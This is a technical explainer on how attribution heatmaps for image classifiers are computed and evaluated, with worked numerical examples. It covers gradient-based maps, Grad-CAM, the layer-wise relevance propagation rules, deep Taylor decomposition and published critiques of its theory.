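# Relevance propagation for neural networks: how attribution maps are computed, tested and used

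## What an attribution map shows

An attribution map scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to one chosen output of a neural network. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap beside the image. They can score the network's internal units in the same way. People use these maps to debug image classifiers, to check whether a classifier relies on the object or on something accidental in the background, and to give image-segmentation software a first guess at where an object is.

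Such maps are needed because the networks are so large. VGG-16, a standard image classifier from 2014, has 16 layers and 138 million weights. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues count 15.5 billion elementary operations in classifying one image of 224 by 224 pixels, too many for anyone to work out by hand why the network gave its answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and its descendants start from the output score and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. The quantity they distribute is called relevance, written $R$.

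### The network and its forward pass

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation. The lowest layer holds the pixel values, and every layer above computes its activations from the layer below. A connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer up has a weight $w_{ij}$, a number that training has set. In the notation of Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, a unit $i$ with activation $m_i$ sends unit $j$ the contribution

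$$z_{ij} = m_i w_{ij}$$

Unit $j$ sums what arrives, adds a constant of its own (the bias $b_j$) and applies an activation function $a$:

$$m_j = a\Big(\sum_i z_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

In image classifiers, $a$ is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose two units with activations 2 and 1 feed unit $j$ through weights 1.5 and −1, and the bias is 0.5. The contributions are 3 and −1, the total with the bias is 2.5, and unit $j$ outputs 2.5. If the second activation rises to 5, the contributions are 3 and −5, the total is −1.5, and unit $j$ outputs zero. The forward pass repeats this calculation for every unit from the pixels to the output. Relevance propagation reuses the contributions $z_{ij}$ on the way back from the output.

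In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. The layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image to produce a feature map, a grid that shows where a certain pattern occurs. A layer has many such sets of weights, each producing its own feature map, and these maps are called channels. Pooling layers shrink the grids. Max-pooling, the common kind, keeps only the largest activation in each small block.

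The top layer has one unit per class, and each unit's value is the logit, the network's raw score for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution methods mostly start from the logit because a class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. For example, with logits of 4 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", the probabilities are 73% and 27%. If the dog logit rises to 5, the cat's probability drops to 12%, although the cat logit has not changed.

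The last term is the gradient. For each input, it measures how fast an output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network, which is why the earliest maps were pictures of the gradient.

### Two questions about a dog and a cat

A network might classify a photograph of a dog and a cat as "dog". *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2021) distinguishes between the pixels that affect the classification most and the pixels that the network identifies as belonging to the class.

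The pixels that most affect a class's logit can differ a good deal from the pixels that belong to the class. In a photo of a dog and a cat, the pixels that belong to the class "dog" are the dog. The pixels with the most effect on the dog logit may include the dog's muzzle, but also the cat's face, if it pushes that logit down, or a strip of lawn, if the network has learned that lawns go with dogs. A map of what belongs to the class "cat" should highlight the cat even if the network's answer was "dog", and Gur and colleagues show an example of this kind in their supplement. They argue that older methods mostly fail here because strongly activated parts of the image dominate the map whichever class is chosen, a problem they call the saliency bias.

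Attribution-guided factorisation (AGF) aims to find the pixels that belong to the class. This is a drawback for anyone debugging a network. If the network classified an image as a dog because of the lawn, a map that fills the dog's outline looks excellent but hides the fault.

### Gradient times input

The simplest signed attribution multiplies each input by its gradient. A linear model with two inputs shows what this does:

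$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 1$$

The linear function $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 1$ outputs 3 at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 4$. Its gradient is 2 for the first input and −1 for the second everywhere. Gradient times input gives 6 and −4, which sum to 2, the output minus the bias. If $x_1$ is 0 instead, its gradient is still 2 even though it adds nothing to the output, while gradient times input correctly gives 0. Samek and colleagues argue against using the gradient alone for this reason, since it measures how the output would respond to a change in a feature rather than what the feature contributed.

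Multiplying by the input gives every pixel with a value of 0 a score of 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. The multiplication also carries edges from the photograph into the map, so a map may look crisp because of the photograph.

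In a deep network the gradient changes from one input to the next, so the gradient-times-input scores are no longer guaranteed to add up to the output. They do add up in a ReLU network without biases, as a derivation in Samek and colleagues shows, because such a network scales with its input (doubling every pixel doubles the logit). Sarpong and Commey (2026) are therefore a little too strict when they write, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the scores add up only when the model is linear. Samek and colleagues still do not trust the scores, because the derivation in effect compares the image with an all-zero image, which is usually very far away, and this produces spurious negative scores. This weakness also matters for relevance propagation, because Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*,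 proved conditions under which one of the original LRP rules gives the same map as gradient times input.

Saturation can also hide an input's effect from gradient-based attribution. If the output equals $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$, then at $x = 3$ both the gradient and gradient times input are zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

### Why raw gradients look noisy

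A plot of a deep classifier's gradient is mostly speckle, with a vague concentration around the object. Researchers disagree about the cause.

Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They took one image, added noise too faint for a person to see, and moved from the original to the noisy copy in small steps. The network classified the image correctly at every step, yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly. To reduce these fluctuations, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, though using more than 50 brings little visible improvement. The averaged maps look cleaner, but the researchers judged them by eye, and a clean map can still misrepresent how the network reached its output.

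In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the correlation between a plain ReLU network's gradients at two different inputs halves with every added layer. In a deep network, the gradient therefore behaves like white noise. With skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and suitable normalisation, the correlation falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth. The proof covers untrained networks, and the authors expect the effect to weaken during training.

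Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) provide the best experimental evidence in *Saliency Strikes Back*, where they trace much of the speckle to max-pooling. In the backward pass, max-pooling sends the gradient only to the unit that had the largest value in each block, which leaves a checkerboard. In a ResNet-50, the fine-grained part of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer, even when the network was untrained. When they swapped in average-pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, the fine-grained part behaved quite differently. They also filtered the fine detail out of the gradient, and the remainder predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well as the full gradient had. So the speckle seems to carry little information about what the network computes.

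Pooling can't fully explain the noise, though. Networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations (tiny changes designed to fool them) have sparse gradient maps, while ordinary networks have noisy ones, so the weights must matter as well as the architecture. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of this difference for two-layer networks. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) attributes the noise to the forward pass, in which networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

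### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) scores positions in the last convolutional layer rather than individual pixels. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is coarse because the layer is a small grid, 14 by 14 in VGG-16, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels in the image.

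The best-known figure in the Grad-CAM paper shows a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same detailed map for both classes. Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", but its maps were too coarse to show the stripes that make the cat a tiger cat. Much of the later work on relevance propagation aims for a single map that is both detailed and class-specific.

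### Red, blue and the meaning of a minus sign

Many methods produce both positive and negative scores. Maps usually show positive scores in red and negative scores in blue, and this shared color scheme makes maps from different methods look more comparable than they are.

| Method | What a negative score means |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Brightening the pixel would lower the logit |
| LRP, in versions that keep the sign | The pixel counts against the class |
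| Relative attributing propagation (RAP) | The pixel had little influence compared with others |
| AGF | The pixel lies outside the class under explanation |

The sign of a raw gradient can depend solely on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. With LRP, the sign shows whether part of the image supports or contradicts the class. If a classifier separates urban scenes from everything else, Samek and colleagues want cars and buildings to score positive and trees negative. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* interprets the sign the same way in its heatmaps of tissue images, where blue marks whatever contradicts the class.

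RAP does not follow this convention. Nam and colleagues state that they separate units by the size of their contribution and ignore its direction. If the cat's face in the photograph strongly lowers the dog logit, a signed LRP map for "dog" can show the face in blue, while a RAP map can show it in red because its contribution is large. A reader who takes blue in a RAP map as evidence against the class will misread the map. Some methods, including Grad-CAM, produce no negative scores.

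### Networks, images and checks

Three kinds of network recur in this literature. VGG, with 16 or 19 layers, is a plain stack of convolutions and max-pooling followed by a few fully connected layers. ResNet, most often with 50 layers, adds skip connections, so relevance propagated backward splits between two paths at every block. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and updates each patch using all the others through attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes separately for each image.

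The images come mainly from two collections. ImageNet's classification set has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, and a separate subset of 4,276 images has object outlines. PASCAL VOC 2012 has 20 object classes, and its images often contain several objects. Its 1,449 validation images also have outlines.

Most of these networks learned from images labeled by people. A self-supervised network learns from a task built from the images themselves, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated, so it has no "dog" logit from which to start an explanation.

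A perturbation test removes pixels in the order a map ranks them and records how the network's output changes. A localisation test compares the high-scoring pixels with boxes or outlines people have drawn around the objects. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other because perturbation relates more directly to which pixels affect the output, while localisation relates more directly to which pixels belong to the class.

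### A short chronology

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, July 2015) presented LRP, including the requirement that relevance keep the same total in every layer (conservation). *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues, December 2015) gave the approach a firmer mathematical basis by replacing one intractable approximation of the whole network with many small ones, one per unit. Later papers usually cite the 2017 journal version of the Deep Taylor paper.

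RAP appeared as a preprint in April 2019 and at the AAAI conference in 2020. AGF followed in December 2020 and at AAAI in 2021. The two papers share two authors, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf. Rules for transformers extend LRP so that it also carries the class score back through attention layers. Sarpong and Commey count this as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. The other, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights across layers and does not propagate relevance.

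## Passing relevance back through one layer

The output unit of the chosen class starts with its logit as relevance, the other classes start with nothing, and a propagation rule then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it. Bach and colleagues describe the division as messages. Unit $j$ in the upper layer sends a message $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ to each unit $i$ below it, under two conditions:

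$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j \qquad\qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

The first condition makes unit $j$ hand down exactly the relevance it has. The second makes the relevance of unit $i$ the sum of what it receives. Together they give both layers the same total, and repeating the step down to the pixels gives conservation:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

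Here $f(x)$ is the logit and $p$ runs over the pixels, so each pixel's score is a share of the logit. In practice, the scores' sum differs slightly from the logit because the biases also contribute to the units' inputs, and the relevance assigned to them doesn't reach any pixel.

Bach and colleagues define LRP by these constraints rather than by a single algorithm. Many rules satisfy the constraints, and a small example shows how much their results can differ.

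### The rules on a small layer

Four units feed two ReLU units, A and B, which have no biases. The network's output is A plus B.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Contribution to A | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Contribution to B | −3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The output is 5, split into a relevance of 3 for A and 2 for B. Unit 4 affects neither A nor B. Unit 1 is the difficult case because it raises A by 3 and lowers B by 3.

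LRP-0, the basic rule, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

A's contributions sum to 3 and its relevance is 3, so it passes down (3, 1, −1, 0). B passes down (−3, 2, 3, 0). Adding these gives the four units relevances of (0, 3, 2, 0). Unit 1 scores zero even though it is the most active of the four. This is reasonable for this output because without unit 1, A would drop to 0 and B would rise to 5, so the output would still be 5.

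LRP-0 produces excessively large scores when large contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a unit with relevance 1 has contributions of 10 and −9.9, they sum to 0.1, so LRP-0 passes down scores of 100 and −99, which still total 1.

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\right)}\, R_j$$

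The sign term makes $\varepsilon$ push the denominator away from zero even when the sum is negative. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the 100 and −99 shrink to about 9.1 and −9. On the example layer, A's denominator grows from 3 to 4 and B's from 2 to 3, so A passes down three quarters of its relevance and B two thirds. The result is (0.25, 2.08, 1.25, 0), and 1.42 of the original 5 is lost. Samek and colleagues regard this loss as useful because it is largest at units with weak or contradictory inputs and leaves a sparser map.

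How much relevance disappears depends on $\varepsilon$, and the values used vary widely. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a software package, gives a default of 0.000001, which does little more than prevent division by zero. The tissue-image study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used 1 in its classification layer. If a paper reports "LRP-epsilon" without the value, readers can't tell how much relevance was lost.

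The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. Write $z^+$ for a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z^-$ for a contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. Then

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The two parameters control how strongly evidence against the class shows up in the map. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, A passes down (4.5, 1.5, −3, 0) and B passes down (−2, 1.6, 2.4, 0), which sum to (2.5, 3.1, −0.6, 0). The terms in each denominator all have the same sign, so they don't cancel.

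The drawback is that the size of a unit's relevance no longer reflects the size of its contribution. Unit 3 contributed −1 to A and received −3 in relevance. Had it contributed −0.01, with A's relevance still at 3, it would also have received −3, because the formula assigns the negative contributions a fixed multiple of A's relevance, however small they are. If a unit receives no negative contributions, the second term passes down nothing and the first passes down twice the unit's relevance, unless the software handles this case separately.

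Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

Under z-plus, A splits its 3 between units 1 and 2 in the ratio 3 to 1, and B splits its 2 between units 2 and 3 in the ratio 2 to 3. The result is (2.25, 1.55, 1.2, 0). If the logit is positive, every score is positive or zero, and the maps look smooth. But unit 1 now ranks first, although removing it would not change the output, because z-plus includes its positive contribution to A and leaves out its negative contribution to B. Over many layers, leaving out negative contributions can also erase the difference between the maps for two classes, which a later section tests.

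The gamma rule is a compromise. It keeps negative contributions but gives positive weights a bonus:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{m_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} m_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches z-plus. With $\gamma = 1$, A's contributions become (6, 2, −1, 0) and B's become (−3, 4, 6, 0), which gives (1.71, 2, 1.29, 0). With $\gamma = 0.25$, the default in Julia-XAI, unit 1 would score 0.97. Unit 1's score therefore rises from 0 toward 2.25 as $\gamma$ increases, and nothing in the example justifies choosing one value of $\gamma$ over another.

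| Rule | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.25 | 2.08 | 1.25 | 0 | 3.58 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 2.5 | 3.1 | −0.6 | 0 | 5 |
| Z-plus | 2.25 | 1.55 | 1.2 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.71 | 2 | 1.29 | 0 | 5 |

Pixels need a rule of their own. Hidden units after a ReLU are never negative, and zero means that a unit found nothing. A pixel value of zero may simply mean black, and black can be exactly what the network is looking for. The bounded-input rule, usually written $z^B$, uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, $l_i$ and $h_i$:

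$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{m_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(m_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}\, R_j$$

In the bounded-input rule, the numerator is the weight times the pixel's distance above the lowest possible value if the weight is positive, or the size of the weight times the pixel's distance below the highest possible value if the weight is negative. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and a unit with relevance 3 receives input from a black pixel with value 0 and weight −2 and a white pixel with value 1 and weight 3. LRP-0 assigns the black pixel 0. The bounded-input rule assigns it 1.2 and the white pixel 1.8, because the unit's sum would have been lower if the black pixel had been brighter. A user has to know the range of pixel values after preprocessing, and the rule cannot mark a pixel as evidence against the class.

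### Why conservation cannot choose between them

Four of the five rows in the table add up to exactly 5, so they satisfy conservation. Yet unit 1 comes first in one of them and ties for last in another, and unit 3 scores 2 under LRP-0 and −0.6 under alpha-beta. Satisfying conservation is therefore not enough to make an attribution right.

It also allows maps that are plainly poor explanations. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon and colleagues call a map consistent if it is conservative and has no negative scores. A consistent map is blank when the network detects nothing. But a map is also consistent if it divides the logit equally among all pixels, or gives all of it to the first pixel. On the example layer, these maps would be (1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 1.25) and (5, 0, 0, 0). Samek and colleagues list the equal split as the flat rule, which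 is used to lower a heatmap's resolution.

Bach and colleagues give a less obvious counterexample, in which each input receives relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. The units of the example layer would get (2.55, 1.1, 1.35, 0). Unit 3 would receive +0.6 from A even though it pushed A down. They also suggest an extra condition that would reduce the number of admissible rules. If a unit's relevance and the sum of the contributions to it are both positive, a larger positive contribution may not receive a smaller share than a smaller positive one. The absolute-value rule still meets this condition, which does not restrict negative contributions. The equal split also meets it, because the condition permits ties.

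Another way to narrow the choice of methods is to state axioms, precise properties that a method either has or lacks. Sarpong and Commey define a more general form of conservation, called completeness, in which the scores sum to the network's output minus its output at some reference input. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any input that never affects the output. Implementation invariance requires the same scores for two networks that compute the same function, even if they are built differently.

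Z-plus breaks both of the last two properties, as a small network shows. The network has two non-negative inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. One hidden unit computes $x_1 + x_2$, another copies $x_2$, and the output subtracts the second unit from the first, which leaves $x_1$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Z-plus sends all the relevance to the first hidden unit, the only positive contributor, and then splits it equally between the inputs. So $x_2$ receives 0.5 although it can never change the output. In a network that computes the same function by passing $x_1$ straight to the output, z-plus gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. LRP-0 gives 1 and 0 in both networks, and the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ gives 0.67 and 0.33 in the first.

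Someone who wants to know how this particular network computes its answer might be willing to give up implementation invariance. The dummy axiom is harder to give up, because a score of 0.5 for an irrelevant input is clearly wrong under most meanings of "contribution".

### LRP-0 is gradient times input

LRP-0 does well on the axioms because, in a ReLU network without biases, it is the same thing as gradient times input. The proof goes one layer at a time. Suppose the relevance of every unit $j$ in the upper layer equals its activation times some factor, $R_j = m_j c_j$. Put this into the LRP-0 formula:

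$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{m_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} m_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, m_j c_j = m_i \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij}\, c_j$$

If unit $j$ is active and has no bias, its activation $m_j$ equals the sum of the contributions it receives, so $m_j$ cancels the denominator. If it is inactive, $m_j = 0$ and it passes back no relevance. The relevance of unit $i$ is therefore also its activation times a factor, $c_i = \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij} c_j$.

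The chain rule computes gradients by the same formula, summing weight times gradient over the active units above each unit. The factor and the gradient are both 1 at the chosen logit, so they are equal in every layer below, and the relevance of a pixel is its value times its gradient. In the example layer, unit 1 has weight 1 to A and −1 to B, so its gradient is 0. The other units have gradients 3, 2 and 0. Multiplying the gradients by the activations gives (0, 3, 2, 0) again.

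If the denominator includes the bias, the cancellation still works and the map is still gradient times input. Only the sum of the map changes, because some of the relevance is assigned to the biases.

LRP-0 thus inherits the noise of the gradient. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, measured this on VGG-16. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested. Their theory attributes this sensitivity to the kink in the ReLU. If a unit has contributions of 10 and −10 at the moment it switches on, LRP-0 abruptly starts to pass down 10 and −10, each multiplied by the unit's factor. Under z-plus, the unit divides up its own relevance, which is still close to zero, so the map changes smoothly.

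### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules up to this point are recipes that someone found sensible. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive them. They begin with the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and gradient at a nearby point. For that point they choose a root, an input $\tilde{x}$ at which the output is zero:

$$f(x) = \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) + \text{higher-order terms}$$

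Each term of the sum is the score of one pixel. In the paper's example, the function detects buildings, and the root is the same photograph with the building blurred. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ is then nonzero only at the building, so the trees and sky score zero. A good root differs from the image only in the object, which suggests choosing the root nearest to the image. At the nearest root of a smooth function, all scores are positive or zero, but they may not add up to the output because the sum omits the higher-order terms.

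This single expansion works badly for a whole network. Finding the nearest root takes a slow search that may not succeed. Samek and colleagues add that there are many roots near an image but few are meaningful, because networks behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data. First-order terms can also miss inputs that affect the output. For example, the function $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$ has a gradient of zero at the origin, so an expansion there gives neither input any credit.

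Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the one large expansion with a small one for every unit. It models the relevance of unit $j$ as its activation times a constant, $R_j = m_j c_j$. An active ReLU unit is linear in its inputs, so its expansion has no higher-order terms. To find a root for unit $j$, start at the activations of the lower layer and move along some direction $v$ until the unit's sum reaches zero. Inserting this root into the expansion gives the message

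$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij} v_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j} v_{i'}}\, R_j$$

The choice of direction determines the rule. If $v_i$ is the activation $m_i$ where the weight $w_{ij}$ is positive, and zero elsewhere, then $w_{ij} v_i$ is the positive contribution $z_{ij}^+$ and the formula is the z-plus rule.

For unit A in the example, the direction is (3, 1, 0, 0). The root is three quarters of the way along it, at (0.75, 0.25, 1, 1), where A's sum is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. Units 1 and 2 have fallen by 2.25 and 0.75. Both have a weight of 1, so these drops equal the scores that z-plus passed down from A.

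Montavon and colleagues choose a direction according to the values the lower layer can take. Activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, so they use the z-plus direction, which only shrinks activations and, as long as the biases are zero or negative, never takes them below zero. Where inputs can take any value, the search moves along the weights to the nearest root, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights (the $w^2$ rule). For pixels with a known range, they use the bounded-input rule.

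Samek and colleagues extend the derivation to the remaining rules. The epsilon rule comes from expanding at a shrunken copy of the activations instead of at a root. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the copy for A is a quarter of the original size, and A's value there is 0.75. For B, the copy is a third of the original size, and B's value is 0.67. These values sum to 1.42, which is the relevance that the epsilon rule lost. Expanding at the origin gives LRP-0, and expanding at a point on a different line gives the gamma rule. Alpha-beta with $\beta$ above zero has no such derivation.

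The weak step is treating $c_j$ as a constant. It is 1 at the output, but in lower layers it depends on the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that two nested sums dilute this dependence enough to ignore it. In the example layer, z-plus gives unit 2 a factor of 1.55, which falls to 1.2 if unit 1's activation rises from 3 to 4, although nothing about unit 2 has changed. Under LRP-0, the factor stays at 3. The assumption is exact for LRP-0 while the same units remain active, but fairly rough for z-plus, the rule it was supposed to justify.

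### Objections to the derivation

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines the theory step by step and concludes that it cannot justify the trust people had placed in it.

Sixt and Landgraf begin with the requirement that a root lie in the same linear region as the input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each region. If the root lies in a different region, the gradient there may be unrelated to the gradient at the input, and the error of the Taylor expansion is unbounded. They prove that working layer by layer, which was meant to make a root easier to find, cannot enlarge the region in which a valid root may lie. Nothing in the propagation rules keeps the roots inside that region.

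To measure how often the roots fall outside the input's region, they built a network with three layers of ten units, random weights and no positive biases, and fed it 1,000 random inputs. The theory requires every root to have the same gradient as the input, but for the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.70% did. In 13.85% of cases the network's output at the root was identical to its output at the original input, so the root explained nothing. Every rule they tested fell short of 100%. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the share of roots in the input's region may be even lower. The network was tiny and untrained, so the percentages are little guide to how often the roots would fail in VGG-16. The result is still enough to serve as a counterexample to a general theory, and deeper networks can have exponentially more regions.

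Suppose, though, that all the roots are valid. If they stay fixed while the input moves slightly within its region, Sixt and Landgraf prove that the recursion collapses to

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. With a root at zero this is gradient times input, the method whose noise the theory was meant to avoid. Fixed roots would be a natural choice, too, since one search per region would then suffice.

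If the roots move with the input, a suitable choice of roots can produce any attribution map. Expanding a layer's relevance requires the derivative of the relevance above it, and that derivative includes the rate at which the root moves. The theory does not restrict this rate.

The same freedom exists within a single layer. Suppose someone wants to give all of A's relevance to unit 3, the only unit that pushed A down. They can raise unit 3's activation from 1 to 4 and leave the others alone. A's sum becomes 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, so (3, 1, 4, 1) is a root with no negative activations. The expansion gives unit 3 its weight of −1 times its change of −3, which is +3, and gives the other units nothing. The calculation is correct, but it shows which unit could have switched A off, which is not what the reader of the heatmap thinks it shows.

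Requiring the nearest root would rule out this example, but it would also rule out z-plus. The nearest root for A is (2, 0, 2, 1), which also has no negative activations. Its distance from the activations is 1.73, compared with 2.37 for the z-plus root.

The developers of LRP see this freedom as a strength. In a chapter that appeared before this critique, Samek and colleagues argue that choosing the root lets a designer fit a rule to each type of layer. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview, by several of the same researchers, that advises users to ask which kind of explanation a person finds most understandable. They take this as an admission that the theory does not determine which explanation to use. Both sides therefore agree that the user chooses, but Sixt and Landgraf have the stronger argument that deep Taylor decomposition does not show a map to be correct.

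Researchers were also debating how well z-plus works in practice. Sixt and two colleagues had reported in 2020 that z-plus maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers. In 2022 Arras, Osman and Samek, who all co-wrote the LRP chapter, found that z-plus picked out the right objects particularly well in a visual question-answering task. They suggested that the problem might become dominant only in extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup and disagreed. A later section covers these experiments along with the tests of class dependence. They test the quality of the maps rather than the derivation, and a rule can pass such tests even if its proof is faulty.

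### Three proposals from 2026

Gibaru and Nyiri try to replace the Taylor argument with an optimisation problem. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections from the output down to the pixels, and they enforce conservation by requiring that no flow appears or vanishes at a unit along the way. The forward pass supplies a reference for how the flow should divide at each unit. Among the flows that satisfy the constraint, they select the one closest to the reference in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Such problems belong to entropic optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving quantities from one place to another as efficiently as possible.

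Taking the positive contributions as the reference gives z-plus. Taking the signed contributions gives LRP-0, once the definition of entropy is extended to negative numbers, and alpha-beta also follows. In each case the flow copies the proportions of the reference, so the relative entropy of the solution is zero. This shows what the rules have in common but doesn't determine which one to use, so the user still has to choose a reference instead of a root.

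The framework also produces new rules. Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation compares the flow with the forward pass connection by connection, so it can't simply copy proportions and needs an iterative calculation. Another rule splits a unit's relevance between positive and negative contributors according to how active the unit is relative to the most active unit in its layer. In the example layer, A is the most active unit, so it passes all its relevance to its positive contributors. B has two thirds of A's activation, so it passes two thirds of its relevance to its positive contributors and one third to unit 1, whose contribution to B is negative. The units in the layer below receive relevances of (2.92, 1.28, 0.8, 0).

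That result is odd for unit 1, which now receives positive relevance both for raising A and for lowering B. But Gibaru and Nyiri report that this rule had the highest faithfulness score of those they tried on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative. On that network, z-plus lost part of the output, and LRP-0 no longer matched gradient times input. They were testing a rule of their own, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

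Sarpong and Commey survey 105 works and sort attribution methods by five choices that a researcher has to make: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which perturbations count as local, and what quantity to conserve. They claim that no method is free of such assumptions, and they cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once. On this view, asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They propose a checklist for reporting the choices. Researchers who used it with LRP would at least report the value of $\varepsilon$ or $\gamma$.

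The overview of the five choices lists LRP only under the last one, what to conserve. LRP arguably also belongs under the choice of reference, because every root in deep Taylor decomposition is a point of comparison. Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that attributions mean nothing without a specified baseline, just as a car's speed means nothing without a fixed reference point. They recommend an input of all zeros, which is a black image. An object detector still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, so they use those outputs as the baseline for the explanation instead of assuming that the baseline output is zero.

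An all-zero reference produces spurious negative scores and gives black pixels no credit, as gradient times input does. Cui and Fan also want to judge methods by attribution error, the gap between the scores and the quantity those scores are supposed to explain. If attribution error compares only the sum of the scores with that quantity, the equal split from earlier in this section has zero error.

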